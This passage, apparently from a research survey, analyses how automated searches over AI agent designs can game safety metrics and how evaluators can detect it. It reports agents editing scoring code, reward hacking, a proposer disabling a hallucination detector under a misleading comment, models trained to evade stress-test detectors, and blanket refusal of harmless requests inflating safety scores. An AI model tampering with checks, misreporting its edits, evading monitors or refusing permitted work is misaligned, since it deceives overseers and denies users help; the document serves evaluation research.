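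|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Because the attacks were scripted, these figures show only what each protection can stop. Locking the scorer, for example, leaves the test data exposed. A search over agent designs has a similar weakness, since a proposer can fit a harness to the search tasks without changing the scoring code, as in the run that scored 100%.

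Atinafu and Cohen also tested agents that were told to improve the score, with no suggestion to cheat. These agents tried to change the scoring code in 50% of attempts and never tried to read the test data during training. Half of all attempts ended with a compromised score when the scorer was unlocked, and none did when it was locked.

The 50% figure comes from two small, old language models, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5-7B. The study combined two types of agent in equal numbers and found the same rate for both models, so the figure may only reflect the mixture, with one type editing the scorer every time and the other never. The study also counted any edit to the scoring program as an attempt at tampering, and a weak model might make such an edit by mistake. Thaman's much lower exploit rates, for recent models from leading developers, are a better guide to current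 agents, although they cover other shortcuts as well as tampering.

The reported and reference scores can differ without tampering. In control runs where the agent edited nothing, they differed in 7 of 120 attempts with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these cases inconclusive and counted an attempt as compromised only if they also found evidence of interference in the edits or file logs. By that standard, the control runs had no false positives.

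The full set of protections added about 2% to the typical running time of the control runs. For the unscripted agents, locking the scorer added 25% to 31%, which Atinafu and Cohen attribute to extra checks and repeated evaluations.

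## How to tell a gamed candidate from a safer one

A gamed candidate and a safer one can have the same safety score, so an evaluator needs evidence beyond the score to tell them apart. This evidence can come from harmless requests, new tasks, altered answers, the edit that produced the candidate, or transcripts of its work. Each of these checks misses some kinds of gaming and wrongly flags some honest candidates.

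### Harmless requests that look harmful

An evaluator can score every candidate on harmless requests as well as attacks, and distrust a safety gain that comes with a loss of helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster caught AgentBreeder's safest agent this way, after its helpfulness score was 43% below the seeds'.

A smaller drop may be due to chance. Suppose the seed and a candidate each answer 250 harmless requests, and both have a true helpfulness rate of 86%. The difference between their measured scores has a standard error of about three points. If the evaluator flags every candidate that scores more than six points below the seed, it will flag about one in 40 candidates that are as helpful as the seed, or roughly five in a search of 200. A candidate whose true rate is three points lower than the seed's will usually pass.

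TruthfulQA, which Rosser and Foerster used, is an imperfect test for this purpose. It measures whether answers are true, so a refusal and a mistake receive the same score. Better accuracy can also hide refusals. If the seed gets 86% of the questions right, a candidate that refuses a tenth of them can match it by getting 95.6% of the rest right. The questions also don't look dangerous, so an agent that declined every request containing the word "poison" would lose very little on TruthfulQA but be useless to a toxicologist.

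Over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest (2024) and OR-Bench are well-known examples for text. A search could eventually fit a fixed list of prompts, and *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) proposes tests that change instead. *AOR-Bench* (2026) extends over-refusal testing to models that process audio.

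*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a stricter design. Its held-out set pairs each harmful prompt with a benign one built around the same anchor, so the subject alone doesn't reveal which is which. An evaluator with such pairs can compute

D = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on their benign partners.

If an agent starts refusing a share q of all requests at random, its safety score rises, but D, the refusal rate on attacks minus the rate on their benign partners, shrinks to (1 − q)D. An evaluator could also use pairs to find out what AgentBreeder's safest agent was reacting to. It seems to have refused about 93% of the attacks and 43% of the TruthfulQA questions, a gap that looks like reasonable judgement. If it also refused 90% of the attacks' benign partners, D would be only three points, and the evaluator would know that the agent was responding to topic or wording.

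D gives no information about answers that are harmless without being refusals. *Safety for Whom?* therefore runs two classifiers over the same answers on its attack benchmarks, one for unsafe content and one for refusals. If 95% of an agent's answers are harmless but only 40% are refusals, the other 55% may be careful answers to the safe part of a request or one-word fragments, so the evaluator needs to read some of them.

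Refusals are easy to miscount. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) started with an existing refusal judge, which wrongly flagged partial refusals and refusals followed by general information. Under the revised instructions, an answer does not count as a refusal if it declines the core request but still offers alternatives or general advice. The new judge agreed closely with manual evaluations.

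One judge prompt in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it directly refuses with a phrase such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". This judge would probably count an apology followed by useful advice as a refusal where another would not, so changing the judge can change a candidate's helpfulness score even when its answers stay the same. A second prompt in the same paper grades refusals from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a shutdown that blocks even related safe requests. Partial refusals score 2, which separates them from outright ones.

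Some false alarms come from the test prompts. If a supposedly harmless prompt asks for something dangerous, a good agent will lose points for refusing it. *Safety for Whom?* filtered a set of apparently harmful prompts called FakeHarm, partly with a classifier that detects actually harmful requests. The filters removed 53 of 2,590 prompts with figurative language and 3 of 765 with technical policy language. An agent deliberately limited to a narrow job will also fail a general helpfulness test.

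A helpfulness test can't detect that a coding agent has hard-coded fixes for the tasks used in the search, because the agent may still answer every harmless request well. The test's harmless requests also need to call for answers with as much content as real requests do, or one-word answers will pass.

### Gains that disappear on new tasks

If a candidate has become safer in general, most of its gain should carry over to tasks that played no part in the search. Yu and colleagues measure the shortfall with a generalisation gap. They define it for a harness with and without one suspicious edit, but it works equally well for a candidate a and its seed a₀:

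gap = [search score of a − search score of a₀] − [held-out score of a − held-out score of a₀].

Suppose the seed scores 50% on both sets. Candidate K scores 80% on the search set and 55% on the held-out set, so it gains 30 points on the first and 5 on the second, a gap of 25. Candidate L scores 70% and 68%, so it gains 20 and 18 points, a gap of 2. The search selects K, although L is much safer on new tasks.

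The full-success rates (working and secure code) that Yu and colleagues report for SecRepoBench allow the same calculation. These are gains over the seed harness in percentage points, with the two held-out sets combined:

| Search method | Search-set gain | Held-out gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Harness | 30.0 | 33.3 | −3.3 |
| DGM | 13.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Meta-Harness, both objectives | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
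| Meta-Harness, functionality only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A harness can have a small gap without being good. The security-only version of Meta-Harness has a gap of zero, but its full-success rate didn't improve on the search set. It gained one task on the similar held-out set but lost one on the dissimilar set.

A harness with a large gap between its search and held-out gains can still be useful. On security alone, Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search set and 23.3 on the held-out tasks, a gap of 13.3. DGM's security gap is 20.0. A rule that rejected every harness with a security gap above ten points would discard both, including the one with by far the largest held-out gain. The held-out gain is the better guide to whether a candidate is safer, and the gap mainly shows how far to distrust the search score.

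Both are noisy on task sets this small. If success rates are near 50% and the outcomes are independent, a gap measured on 30 search tasks and 60 held-out tasks has a standard error of about 16 points, which is larger than any gap in the table. Comparing the two harnesses task by task would reduce the error, since they face the same tasks.

Luck also inflates the gap for a winner that hasn't gamed the metric. In the earlier calculation with 200 equally safe candidates, the winner's search score was 14 points too high, and all 14 would appear as a gap. An evaluator can remove some of this error by running the winner on the search set again and calculating the gap from the new score.

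An agent that refuses everything passes this test, because it refuses new attacks as readily as old ones. The test also fails to detect a change to the scoring if the same broken scorer marks the held-out tasks. If Zhang and colleagues had given candidate 114 three new tasks, their detector would still have had no markers to find.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

An evaluator can also alter the answers themselves and watch how the score responds. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, developed a test of this kind for judge models. Given an answer y with the judge's score J(y), they make five versions with different formatting, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. They make another five that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its main information. The average drops in score are

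Δ_fmt = J(y) − average score of the reformatted versions,

Δ_cnt = J(y) − average score of the reworded versions,

and the test statistic is

G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The test flags an answer when G exceeds 0.6, a threshold chosen to agree with human labels. If a judge gives an answer 8.0, its reformatted versions 6.5 and its reworded versions 7.5, then G is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. Most of the score's sensitivity is to layout, so the test flags the answer.

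Automatic checks test whether each altered version keeps the original's meaning, and about 94% of the reformatted versions and 92% of the reworded ones pass. Akter and colleagues want Δ_cnt to measure how the judge responds to better or worse content, but if rewording preserves the meaning, Δ_cnt measures only how the judge responds to wording. G then compares sensitivity to layout with sensitivity to wording. A safety version of the test could replace a harmless answer with a harmful one and check that the score falls.

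The formula can also give values outside its stated range when a change raises the score. Akter and colleagues say that G lies between 0 and 1, but one of their examples, with Δ_fmt = 0.31 and Δ_cnt = −0.12, gives about 1.6. If the score barely responds to either change, a tiny difference can push G to nearly 1. Requiring a minimum Δ_fmt would prevent such false alarms.

They support the test with a theorem. If G exceeds a threshold τ, the judge's score should exceed the true human preference on average by at least

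τ/(1 − τ) · Δ_cnt,

minus allowances for errors in the checks. With τ = 0.6, the factor is 1.5. The proof drops a term that could be negative, so it holds only if the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted answers. The bound also becomes empty when Δ_cnt is near zero, as it would be for a judge that responded only to layout.

### How well the stress test works

In their language-model experiments, Akter and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on four tasks, including one on safety and refusal. They used two training methods and two judge models, and sampled answers at ten points during training. Three people rated each of 1,200 pairs of answers. About 17% of cases were gamed overall, compared with 21.3% in the safety task with GPT-4 as the judge. In that task, models learned to hedge in ways that raised the judge's scores without making the answers safer.

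The stress test was combined with two other detectors, one for a falling correlation between judge and human scores and one for invalid reasoning. Together, they had a headline precision (the share of flagged cases that were really gamed) of 74.2% and a recall (the share of gamed cases that were flagged) of 78.6%. Other tables in the paper give 71.7% and 75.2% for what appears to be the same comparison. Removing the stress test lowers F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, so the test helps, but the other two detectors account for most of the performance.

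The stress test alone detects gaming through format with 78.4% precision and 72.1% recall. It does poorly on exploits that don't depend on format, catching between 11.7% and 18.3% in tests on 150 cases each of confident hallucination, agreement with the user and invented citations. The correlation detector caught 67% to 71% of the same cases, but it needs human scores, which are rarely available in a search that evaluates hundreds of candidates.

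The paper also gives a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for reinforcement learning, on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. These figures come from six other detectors, which look for things like unusual reward patterns and unauthorised access to the reward function. The same figures for the same detectors had already appeared in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). None of the six alters an answer and scores it again, so the figures are not evidence for the stress test.

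Precision would be much lower in a search where gaming is rare. The combined detector wrongly flags about 6.2% of honest cases. If two of 200 candidates were gamed, it would on average catch 1.6 of them and flag 12 honest ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right. This calculation treats each candidate as a single case, but a candidate gives many answers, so an evaluator could get a more reliable result by comparing the candidate's share of flagged answers with the seed's.

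The test would expose a candidate whose safety score depends on a layout or phrase that the judge scores highly. It would miss most refusals, because the judge scores a refusal the same whether it is written as a paragraph or as bullet points. It would also miss a scorer that always returns 100%, since both differences would be zero. Swapping in a harmful answer would reveal that fault.

The same idea extends to altered tasks. In the invented example of the 256-byte buffer, where a patch blocks only names of exactly 5,000 bytes, the evaluator could rerun the exploit with a 4,999-byte name. This kind of test can also raise false alarms, because some changes that look trivial aren't. Gringras found that removing the answer options changed models' safety scores by up to 20 points, with no gaming involved.

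### Reading the edit

Tests with altered answers or new tasks can show that something is wrong, but a reviewer who reads the code may see what it is. Yu and colleagues use a language model as the reviewer. The model is given the difference between a child harness and its parent, along with the proposer's diagnosis of what needed fixing. It returns an overfitting risk score from 0 to 1 and one line naming what the edit seems to fit. The search rejects the child if the score exceeds a threshold.

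They withhold the records of failed tasks from this judge. An edit that repairs a real failure always has a plausible justification, so they argue that a judge shown the failure will end up accepting every edit.

To find out what the judge can detect, they designed an experiment with planted edits. It starts from five real children taken from different generations and different parts of the search. For each child, they make copies that differ from it by exactly one planted edit:

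| Group | Edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 4 | Special code for tasks listed by name |
| Structural | 4 | A branch for a pairing of file type and crash type found only in the search set |
| Semantic | 3 | Advice that is true of the search set's mix of crashes but false in general |
| Suspicious but general | 4 | A tool named after the benchmark whose code would work on any benchmark |

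The lexical edits contain telltale text that a simple search could find. The structural ones contain no such text, and the semantic ones would seem sensible to most readers. The suspicious-but-general edits are controls. A judge that rejected every mention of the benchmark would catch all the lexical edits but also reject useful tools. One control is a probe that builds the program and tries an exploit on it. Yu and colleagues credit this probe for much of their best harness's success.

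The judge scores the original and the altered copies in random order, without labels showing which is which. It scores each version three times, and the majority verdict counts. McNemar's test for paired data then uses only the pairs whose verdicts differ. If the judge couldn't detect the planted edit, it would be as likely to flag only the original as only the altered copy.

With five children, this test can't establish much about any single kind of edit. Even if the judge flagged all five altered copies and none of the originals, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%, just above the usual 5% threshold. Pooling the four lexical edits gives 20 pairs, but they share the same five originals, so they are not independent.

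The labels are also sometimes questionable. Yu and colleagues treat the lexical and structural edits as overfitted by definition. But one structural edit sets the number of retries to the value that scored best on the search set, and one control is a general retry policy whose default happens to come from the search set. A judge could hardly tell these two apart, and the tuned number might work well outside the search set.

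They test the semantic edits and the controls by the generalisation gap. A real overfit should raise the search score without raising the held-out score, and they relabel or drop any semantic edit that doesn't do this. This is sensible in principle, but it relies on the same 30 search tasks and 60 held-out tasks, so an edit that affects one or two tasks would be very hard to verify.

How well the judge works is unknown, because the paper describes the experiment's design, which requires 240 judge calls and 35 held-out evaluations, but reports no detection or false-alarm rates, either overall or for any group of edits. It also gives no results for the planned comparison with a judge from a different model family. Yu and colleagues recommend the judge only as a low-compute screen before held-out testing, partly because planted edits cover only the kinds of overfitting that somebody thought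 of.

A reviewer can't save time by reading only the large edits. In a separate analysis of Harmony Harness's BaxBench runs, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between how much two harnesses differed in code and how much they differed in score, across 465 pairs. Some pairs with nearly identical code had scores as much as 0.9 apart, equivalent to a 90-point drop in one of the two objectives. Only 31 of the 137 harnesses had scores, so the sample may be unrepresentative, but the analysis gives no support for assuming that small edits are safe.

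The proposer's description of an edit is also unreliable. Yu and colleagues checked these descriptions against the files that had changed, because a proposer can write at length about security and change only a comment. When an edit disabled Zhang and colleagues' hallucination detector, the comment on it described a format change.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript records the agent's input, tool calls and answers. It can show what an edit does even when the code looks harmless. For example, an instruction to be careful may make the agent decline ordinary requests. Yu and colleagues read the winning harness's transcripts and found that their perfect score was false.

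How many transcripts an evaluator needs depends on how often the exploit appears. If it appears in 10% of the successful attempts, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one example. If it appears in 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 for a similar chance. The best place to look is among tasks where the candidate succeeded and its parent failed, because those tasks produced the gain in score.

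People reading transcripts also have to recognise an exploit. Three experts labelled each episode in the reinforcement-learning data, and Akter and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.90 for agents that interfered with their own reward signal and 0.76 for agents whose behaviour had drifted from the intended goal. The second figure still shows good agreement, but the difference suggests that transcripts give firmer evidence of tampering than of subtler gaming.

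An agent can behave unusually without gaming its metric. Akter and colleagues examined 50 false alarms from their reinforcement-learning detectors and found that 42% involved new but legitimate strategies, often early in training. One simulated runner triggered the alarm when it tried moving backwards, which eventually improved its energy efficiency by 12%. Another 18% involved agents that performed badly without exploiting anything. A human reviewer could make the same mistakes, particularly after seeing a suspicious score.

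Language models can do some of the reading. The reasoning detector that Akter and colleagues combined with the stress test looks for answers that become more accurate while the reasoning behind them gets worse. It reached an F1 of 71.1% on school maths problems. An automated reader may invent its evidence, though. When the proposer in Yu and colleagues' system diagnoses a failure, it must quote at least 24 characters from the records, and a program checks that the quotation appears there. The same rule would suit a model that reads transcripts.

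Transcripts are only as trustworthy as the software that writes them. If the agent writes its own log, as DGM's candidates did, the log can omit the events that matter. Even with a complete transcript, a reader can't judge whether unfamiliar C code is secure without knowing what to look for.

### No single criterion covers all three kinds of gaming

The table sets the criteria against empty answers (refusals and replies with no useful content), fitting the search tasks, and changing how answers are scored:

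| Criterion | Empty answers | Fitting the tasks | Changing the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | Strong, if they resemble the attacks and demand content | None | None with the same scorer |
| Gain on new tasks | None | Strong, with enough tasks | Only with a separate scorer |
| Altered answers or tasks | Weak | Partial, if the change affects what the agent relies on | Strong, if the evaluator swaps in a harmful answer |
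| Reading the edit | Partial: explicit refusal rules | Partial: hard-coded fixes | Partial: visible changes to logs or tests |
| Reading transcripts | Strong | Partial | Strong, if the agent doesn't write the log |

These ratings are judgements from the cases above, since nobody has run all five criteria on the same set of gamed candidates.

A test exposes an exploit only if it changes something the exploit depends on. Blanket refusal scores well because every prompt in the safety test is an attack, so adding harmless requests will expose it but adding new attacks will not. A hard-coded fix works for particular tasks, so only testing on different tasks will expose it. A change to the scoring affects every task that uses the same scorer, so exposing it requires a different scorer. Reading the edit or the transcript can reveal an exploit without changing the test, but the reader has to recognise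 it.

Combining criteria closes many of these gaps but causes more false alarms. If a candidate that wasn't gaming the metric had an independent 5% chance of failing each of five checks, it would fail at least one of them 23% of the time. An evaluator can treat a failed check as a reason to look more closely rather than as proof of gaming.

### Why a criterion weakens when it guides selection

All of this assumes that the search has not already selected for passing the test. Suppose a detector catches 78.6% of gamed candidates, and a proposer keeps producing gamed variants, each with an independent chance of escaping. After ten variants, the chance that at least one has escaped is 91%. Running the same detector on the winner will then find nothing, because the detector misses every gamed variant that survived. Ofria's filter for fast-replicating organisms failed in much the same way.

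Akter and colleagues observed a milder version. They fine-tuned models that had a description of the stress test and instructions to keep gaming the judge without being caught. The stress test's precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9% and its recall from 78.6% to 68.7%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. When the models had to evade all three detectors and a judge with stricter instructions, the combination's precision was 78.1% and its recall 74.3%. The comparable figures without evasion are probably 78.9% and 79.1%, so the combination lost much less than the stress test did.

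The other criteria have the same weakness. A held-out set becomes a second search set once its scores decide which candidates survive. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* makes a refusal judge part of the training reward. This should reduce refusals, but a low refusal rate from that judge is then no longer independent evidence that it did. A model could get a low rate by giving vague answers that never apologise, although the reward also includes a helpfulness score from a second model, which makes this harder.

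An evaluator can keep some independent evidence by holding back part of each test. Akter and colleagues tried three kinds of alteration they had not used in development, such as reordering sentences and switching between formal and casual language. With the same threshold, F1 fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. A search could screen its candidates with one set of alterations and test the final design with another, as long as nobody uses the second set's results to choose between candidates.

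## How excluding gamed candidates changes the final choice

When an evaluator excludes a candidate that it judges to have gamed its safety score, another candidate takes its place and the search's reported result changes. AgentBreeder shows the size of this change because Rosser and Foerster published scores for both the design they rejected and the one they chose.

### AgentBreeder's exclusion rule

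At the end of each run, Rosser and Foerster excluded the designs they judged to have gamed the safety metric. They then chose the remaining design with the highest total of capability and safety. They gave no numerical threshold for helpfulness, so others cannot apply exactly the same rule.

These are the held-out scores of the published designs, in percent. The totals are calculated from them:

| Run and design | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness | Capability + safety (calculated) |
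|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, most capable | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 | 125.4 |
| DROP, safest (chosen) | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 148.0 |
| MMLU, most capable | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 | 139.2 |
| MMLU, safest (chosen) | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 | 168.4 |
| GPQA, most capable | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 91.2 |
| GPQA, safest | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 | 126.4 |
| GPQA, chosen | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 | 86.0 |

Excluding gamed candidates did not change the final choice in the DROP and MMLU runs, where the safest design also had the highest total score. In the GPQA run, it replaced a design that scored 95.2% on safety with one that scored 49.2%. The replacement scored 37.2 points higher on helpfulness and 5.6 points higher on capability.

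The replacement also has the lowest total of the three published GPQA designs. On these figures, the rule must also have excluded the most capable design, which has a helpfulness score of 57.6%. The paper still uses that design for one of its headline results, a 21.0% improvement in GPQA capability over the best seed (39.2 against 32.4). The chosen design improved on that seed by only 13.6%. The paper's conclusion presents the 21.0% and the average safety gain as achieved together, although the two figures rely on different designs from the GPQA run.

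### The reported gain with and without the gamed design

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety uplift of 79.4% and a maximum of 110.7%. Both figures can be reproduced, up to rounding, by comparing each chosen design with the safest seed, Step-Back Abstraction, which scored 40.8%:

uplift = (safety score − 40.8) / 40.8.

| Run | Uplift with the exclusion (calculated) | Uplift without it (calculated) |
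|---|---|---|
| DROP | 110.8% | 110.8% |
| MMLU | 106.9% | 106.9% |
| GPQA | 20.6% | 133.3% |
| Average | 79.4% | 117.0% |

Keeping the gamed design would have raised the average to 117.0% and the maximum to 133.3%. The average gain over the safest seed would have been 47.7 percentage points instead of 32.4, so removing one design from one of three runs reduced the average gain by about a third.

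The runs also differed more than the average suggests. Two of them more than doubled the best seed's safety score, while the third improved on it by 8.4 points.

### Adding helpfulness to the total

The paper's table labels the chosen designs as maximising capability, safety and helpfulness together. A simple sum of the three scores would have picked the gamed GPQA design, which totals 176.0 on the published test figures, over the chosen one, which totals 172.8. Ranking by that sum would therefore still require a separate step to exclude gamed designs.

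A difference of 3.2 points is well within the uncertainty of six noisy scores, and the order may have been reversed on whatever scores Rosser and Foerster used to choose. The sum is also sensitive to the weighting. Counting each point of helpfulness as 1.1 points instead of 1 would make the chosen design win, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either weight.

For two objectives, Yu and colleagues pick the design whose weakest score is highest. That rule doesn't solve the problem either. Capability is the lowest of the three scores for every published GPQA design, so helpfulness doesn't affect the choice. The rule would pick the most capable design, which lost a third of its helpfulness. Requiring a minimum helpfulness score avoids both problems.

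### Moving the threshold

Since the paper gives no minimum, one can ask which minimum would lead to the published choices. Applying different minimums to the published designs, and then taking the highest total of capability and safety, gives these calculated results:

| Minimum helpfulness | DROP safety | MMLU safety | GPQA safety | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% or lower | 86.0 | 84.4 | 95.2 | 117.0% |
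| Above 49.6%, up to 57.6% | 86.0 | 84.4 | 52.0 | 81.7% |
| Above 57.6%, up to 76.0% | 86.0 | 84.4 | 49.2 | 79.4% |
| Above 76.0%, up to 81.2% | 86.0 | 54.0 | 49.2 | 54.6% |

The seeds' mean helpfulness is 86.2%. The published choices don't depend on a finely tuned threshold, since a rule that tolerated a relative loss of about 12% to 33% would reproduce them. The exclusion of the 95.2% design is particularly robust, since only a tolerance above 42% would admit it.

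The MMLU choice is less secure. With a 10% tolerance, the minimum helpfulness is 77.6%, which excludes the chosen design at 76.0%. Replacing it with the only other published MMLU design, which has a safety score of 54.0%, lowers the average uplift from 79.4% to 54.6%. The chosen design missed the minimum by about four answers on a 250-question test, and its helpfulness score has a margin of error of 5.2 points, or 13 answers.

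Capability could have a minimum too. The seeds average 69.9% on DROP, so a 10% tolerance would require 62.9% and exclude the chosen DROP design, which scored 62.0%. If both minimums applied, the best remaining DROP design would have a safety score of 46.4%, and the average uplift would fall to 22.2%. Both designs with large safety gains therefore lost slightly more than a tenth on another metric.

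### What the published figures leave open

Each run produced 200 new designs, but the paper reports only two or three of them. With a minimum of 77.6%, the MMLU winner might be an unpublished design with a safety score above 54.0%. Its score could hardly be lower, because its capability and safety would have to add up to at least 139.2, the most capable design's total, and its capability could not exceed that design's 85.2. Its safety score also could not exceed 84.4%, the highest in the run. The average under a 10% helpfulness tolerance is therefore between 54.6% and 79.4%.

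This reasoning assumes that Rosser and Foerster chose based on test scores. They may have chosen based on search-set scores and then reported test scores. That would be the better procedure, but search-set totals could rank the designs differently.

The GPQA result also remains uncertain after the exclusion. The chosen design's safety score is 49.2 ± 6.8 and the safest seed's is 40.8 ± 5.6, so the intervals overlap, though this doesn't prove that the two are equally safe. If they were, and the errors were independent, a gap of at least 8.4 points would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence that the design is safer than the average seed, which scored 28.4%, is much stronger.

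### A search with a stated minimum

*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a numerical minimum for useful work, which AgentBreeder lacks. Its search looks for harnesses that resist prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions from an attacker. A candidate qualifies only if it keeps at least 80% of the initial harness's successes on every measure of useful work. The same rule, applied to helpfulness in AgentBreeder with the seeds' mean as the reference, would set a minimum of 69.0% and reproduce all three published choices.

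Wang and colleagues also reproduced several hand-designed defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. It has three measures of useful work: ordinary tasks, a set of "validator" tasks, and tasks that the agent must complete while under attack. The minimums in the last row are calculated from the initial harness's results:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks (of 60) | Validator tasks (of 28) | Tasks under attack (of 560) | Successful attacks (of 560) |
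|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 27 | 28 | 202 | 282 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| MELON | 3 | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| AgentWatcher | 23 | 28 | 53 | 0 |
| Evolved harness | 28 | 25 | 219 | 17 |
| Minimum to qualify | 22 | 23 | 162 | – |

Selecting on attack success rate alone would favour CaMeL, MELON or AgentWatcher over the evolved harness. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the ordinary tasks. AgentWatcher would pass the minimums for ordinary and validator tasks and fail only the one for tasks under attack, where it completed 53 and needed 162. An evaluator who checked usefulness only on tasks without an attack would have kept it. These results come from a rival team's reproductions with a weak model, so they are poor evidence about the defences themselves, but they show why a minimum on usefulness has to cover the conditions in which the safety score rises.

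On a second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the evolved harness lowered attack success from 82.6% to 62.0%, while helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%. The harness kept 88% of the initial helpfulness, the same share as AgentBreeder's MMLU choice, so both pass the 80% cutoff but would fail a 90% cutoff.

A stricter minimum for usefulness also changed the result of another comparison by Wang and colleagues, who ran their search with and without feedback from newly evolved attacks. Under the 80% rule, the search without feedback found a harness that allowed at most 32 successful attacks out of 560. When they counted only harnesses at least as useful as their own selected harness, the best result from that search was 146 successful attacks, while the search with feedback still reached 17. This stricter minimum favours the search with feedback because the selected harness, which also allowed 17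 attacks, meets it by definition.

One weakness of a minimum is that it doesn't reward helpfulness above that level, so a design can give up helpfulness down to the minimum in exchange for a few points of safety. Yu and colleagues saw a related effect when they used a security threshold to accept or reject candidates during a search. With the threshold, 60.0% of results on the search set were both working and secure code, compared with 70.0% under a weighted sum and 76.7% under their own rule. They argue that a threshold stops rewarding security once a candidate reaches it. This argument applies less to a final choice like AgentBreeder's, which still maximises capability and safety among the remaining designs.

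### Wrongly excluding and wrongly keeping a design

A strict helpfulness rule would replace the MMLU choice, which has a safety score of 84.4%, with an agent that scores 54.0%. This would sacrifice real safety if the MMLU choice did not game the metric and its answers are only somewhat clumsy. But if its score comes mostly from refusing harmless requests, keeping it would give users a worse agent and readers an inflated result.

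An evaluator can roughly calculate how likely gaming must be to justify excluding the design. Suppose the design's true safety is 84.4% if it is honest and 28.4%, the seeds' average, if it is gamed, while the replacement's is 54.0%. Wrongly excluding the design then loses 30.4 points of safety, and wrongly keeping it loses 25.6. If every lost point matters equally, the evaluator should exclude the design when the chance of gaming exceeds 54%. If points lost by wrongly keeping it matter three times as much, because people will rely on the published score, the cutoff falls to 28%.

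Wrongly keeping a gamed design is probably worse than wrongly excluding a sound one when the result is published, since other researchers may build on the design without repeating the helpfulness test. But before deciding on a borderline design, the evaluator can usually test it on a few hundred more harmless requests, including some that resemble the attacks. This costs very little compared with the search itself, which costs about $200.

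A strict exclusion rule can remove honest candidates along with gamed ones. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) audited kernels, short programs that perform one operation on a graphics chip and are scored on speed. After stricter tests had removed many of the exploits, two judge models examined the 453 fast kernels that remained. Both judges flagged six of them, four real exploits and two legitimate kernels. One judge alone flagged 34 others, and the other judge alone flagged eight. Excluding every kernel that either judge flagged would remove 48, while excluding only those that both flagged would remove six.

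Agreement is not necessarily the better rule. The 34 were mostly arguable differences in how a kernel handles unusual values. The eight contained wrong algebra that happened to give answers within the permitted error on the hidden tests. *KernelBench-Verified* does not count them as exploits. If the definition of gaming ignores intent, there is a good case for counting a fast kernel that passes with the wrong algebra.

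*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also requires two checks to agree, but its checks fail for different reasons. One searches the submitted code for known exploits, and can wrongly flag a correct solution that contains an exploit it doesn't need. The other flags submissions that pass a weak evaluator but fail a strict one, which can happen for reasons unrelated to cheating. A safety search could similarly check for both a loss of helpfulness and transcripts that show the agent refusing harmless requests.

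When a winner is excluded, its replacement needs a fresh evaluation as much as the winner did. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studied searches that evolve skills for agents and found that, with realistic budgets, selection based on test runs picked the better of two candidates 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Those tests measured performance rather than safety, and a gap of 46 points is much easier to detect than the differences between ordinary candidates. But the replacement usually comes from among those ordinary candidates, so the search may not have reliably picked the best one.

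A design excluded from the final choice can stay in the archive. *Organon* (2026) describes evolutionary searches in which some candidates scored zero only because they broke a rule about importing code. The search agent measured their speed itself and, based on the results, kept them available as parents. In another task, it gave zero-scoring candidates a small chance of selection because it found that they held the real designs. A gamed safety design may likewise contain a useful component alongside its refusal rule.

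### Reporting what was excluded

With AgentBreeder's published scores, the average uplift ranges from 54.6% to 117.0% depending on the helpfulness minimum. Researchers who choose the minimum after seeing the results can therefore determine much of their headline result, even unintentionally. Fixing the rule before the search prevents this. Yu and colleagues do so for their final choice by stating a formula that uses only the search set, not the held-out tasks, and breaks ties in favour of the earlier generation. A complete rule would also specify the helpfulness test, the reference design and the minimum.

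The number of excluded candidates and the reasons for excluding them also matter. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes a search for kernels that run in fewer processor cycles. The full system's best valid result was 1,138 cycles. Without the part that protects the evaluation, two of the three runs turned to reward hacking and produced no valid result, while the third reached 1,167 cycles. Someone who saw only the best result with and without protection would conclude that the protection hardly mattered.

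The number of rejected candidates can overstate how many were gamed, because some are rejected for other reasons. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, 33 of 128 attempts at a new harness qualified. The other 95 include harnesses that crashed or never finished the evaluation, as well as those that lost too much useful work. A lower number of rejections is also not a sign of a better search. A simpler search that built each harness on the previous one had 63 qualifying candidates, but its best harness let 28.0% of attacks succeed, compared with 9.3% for the best harness from the first search.

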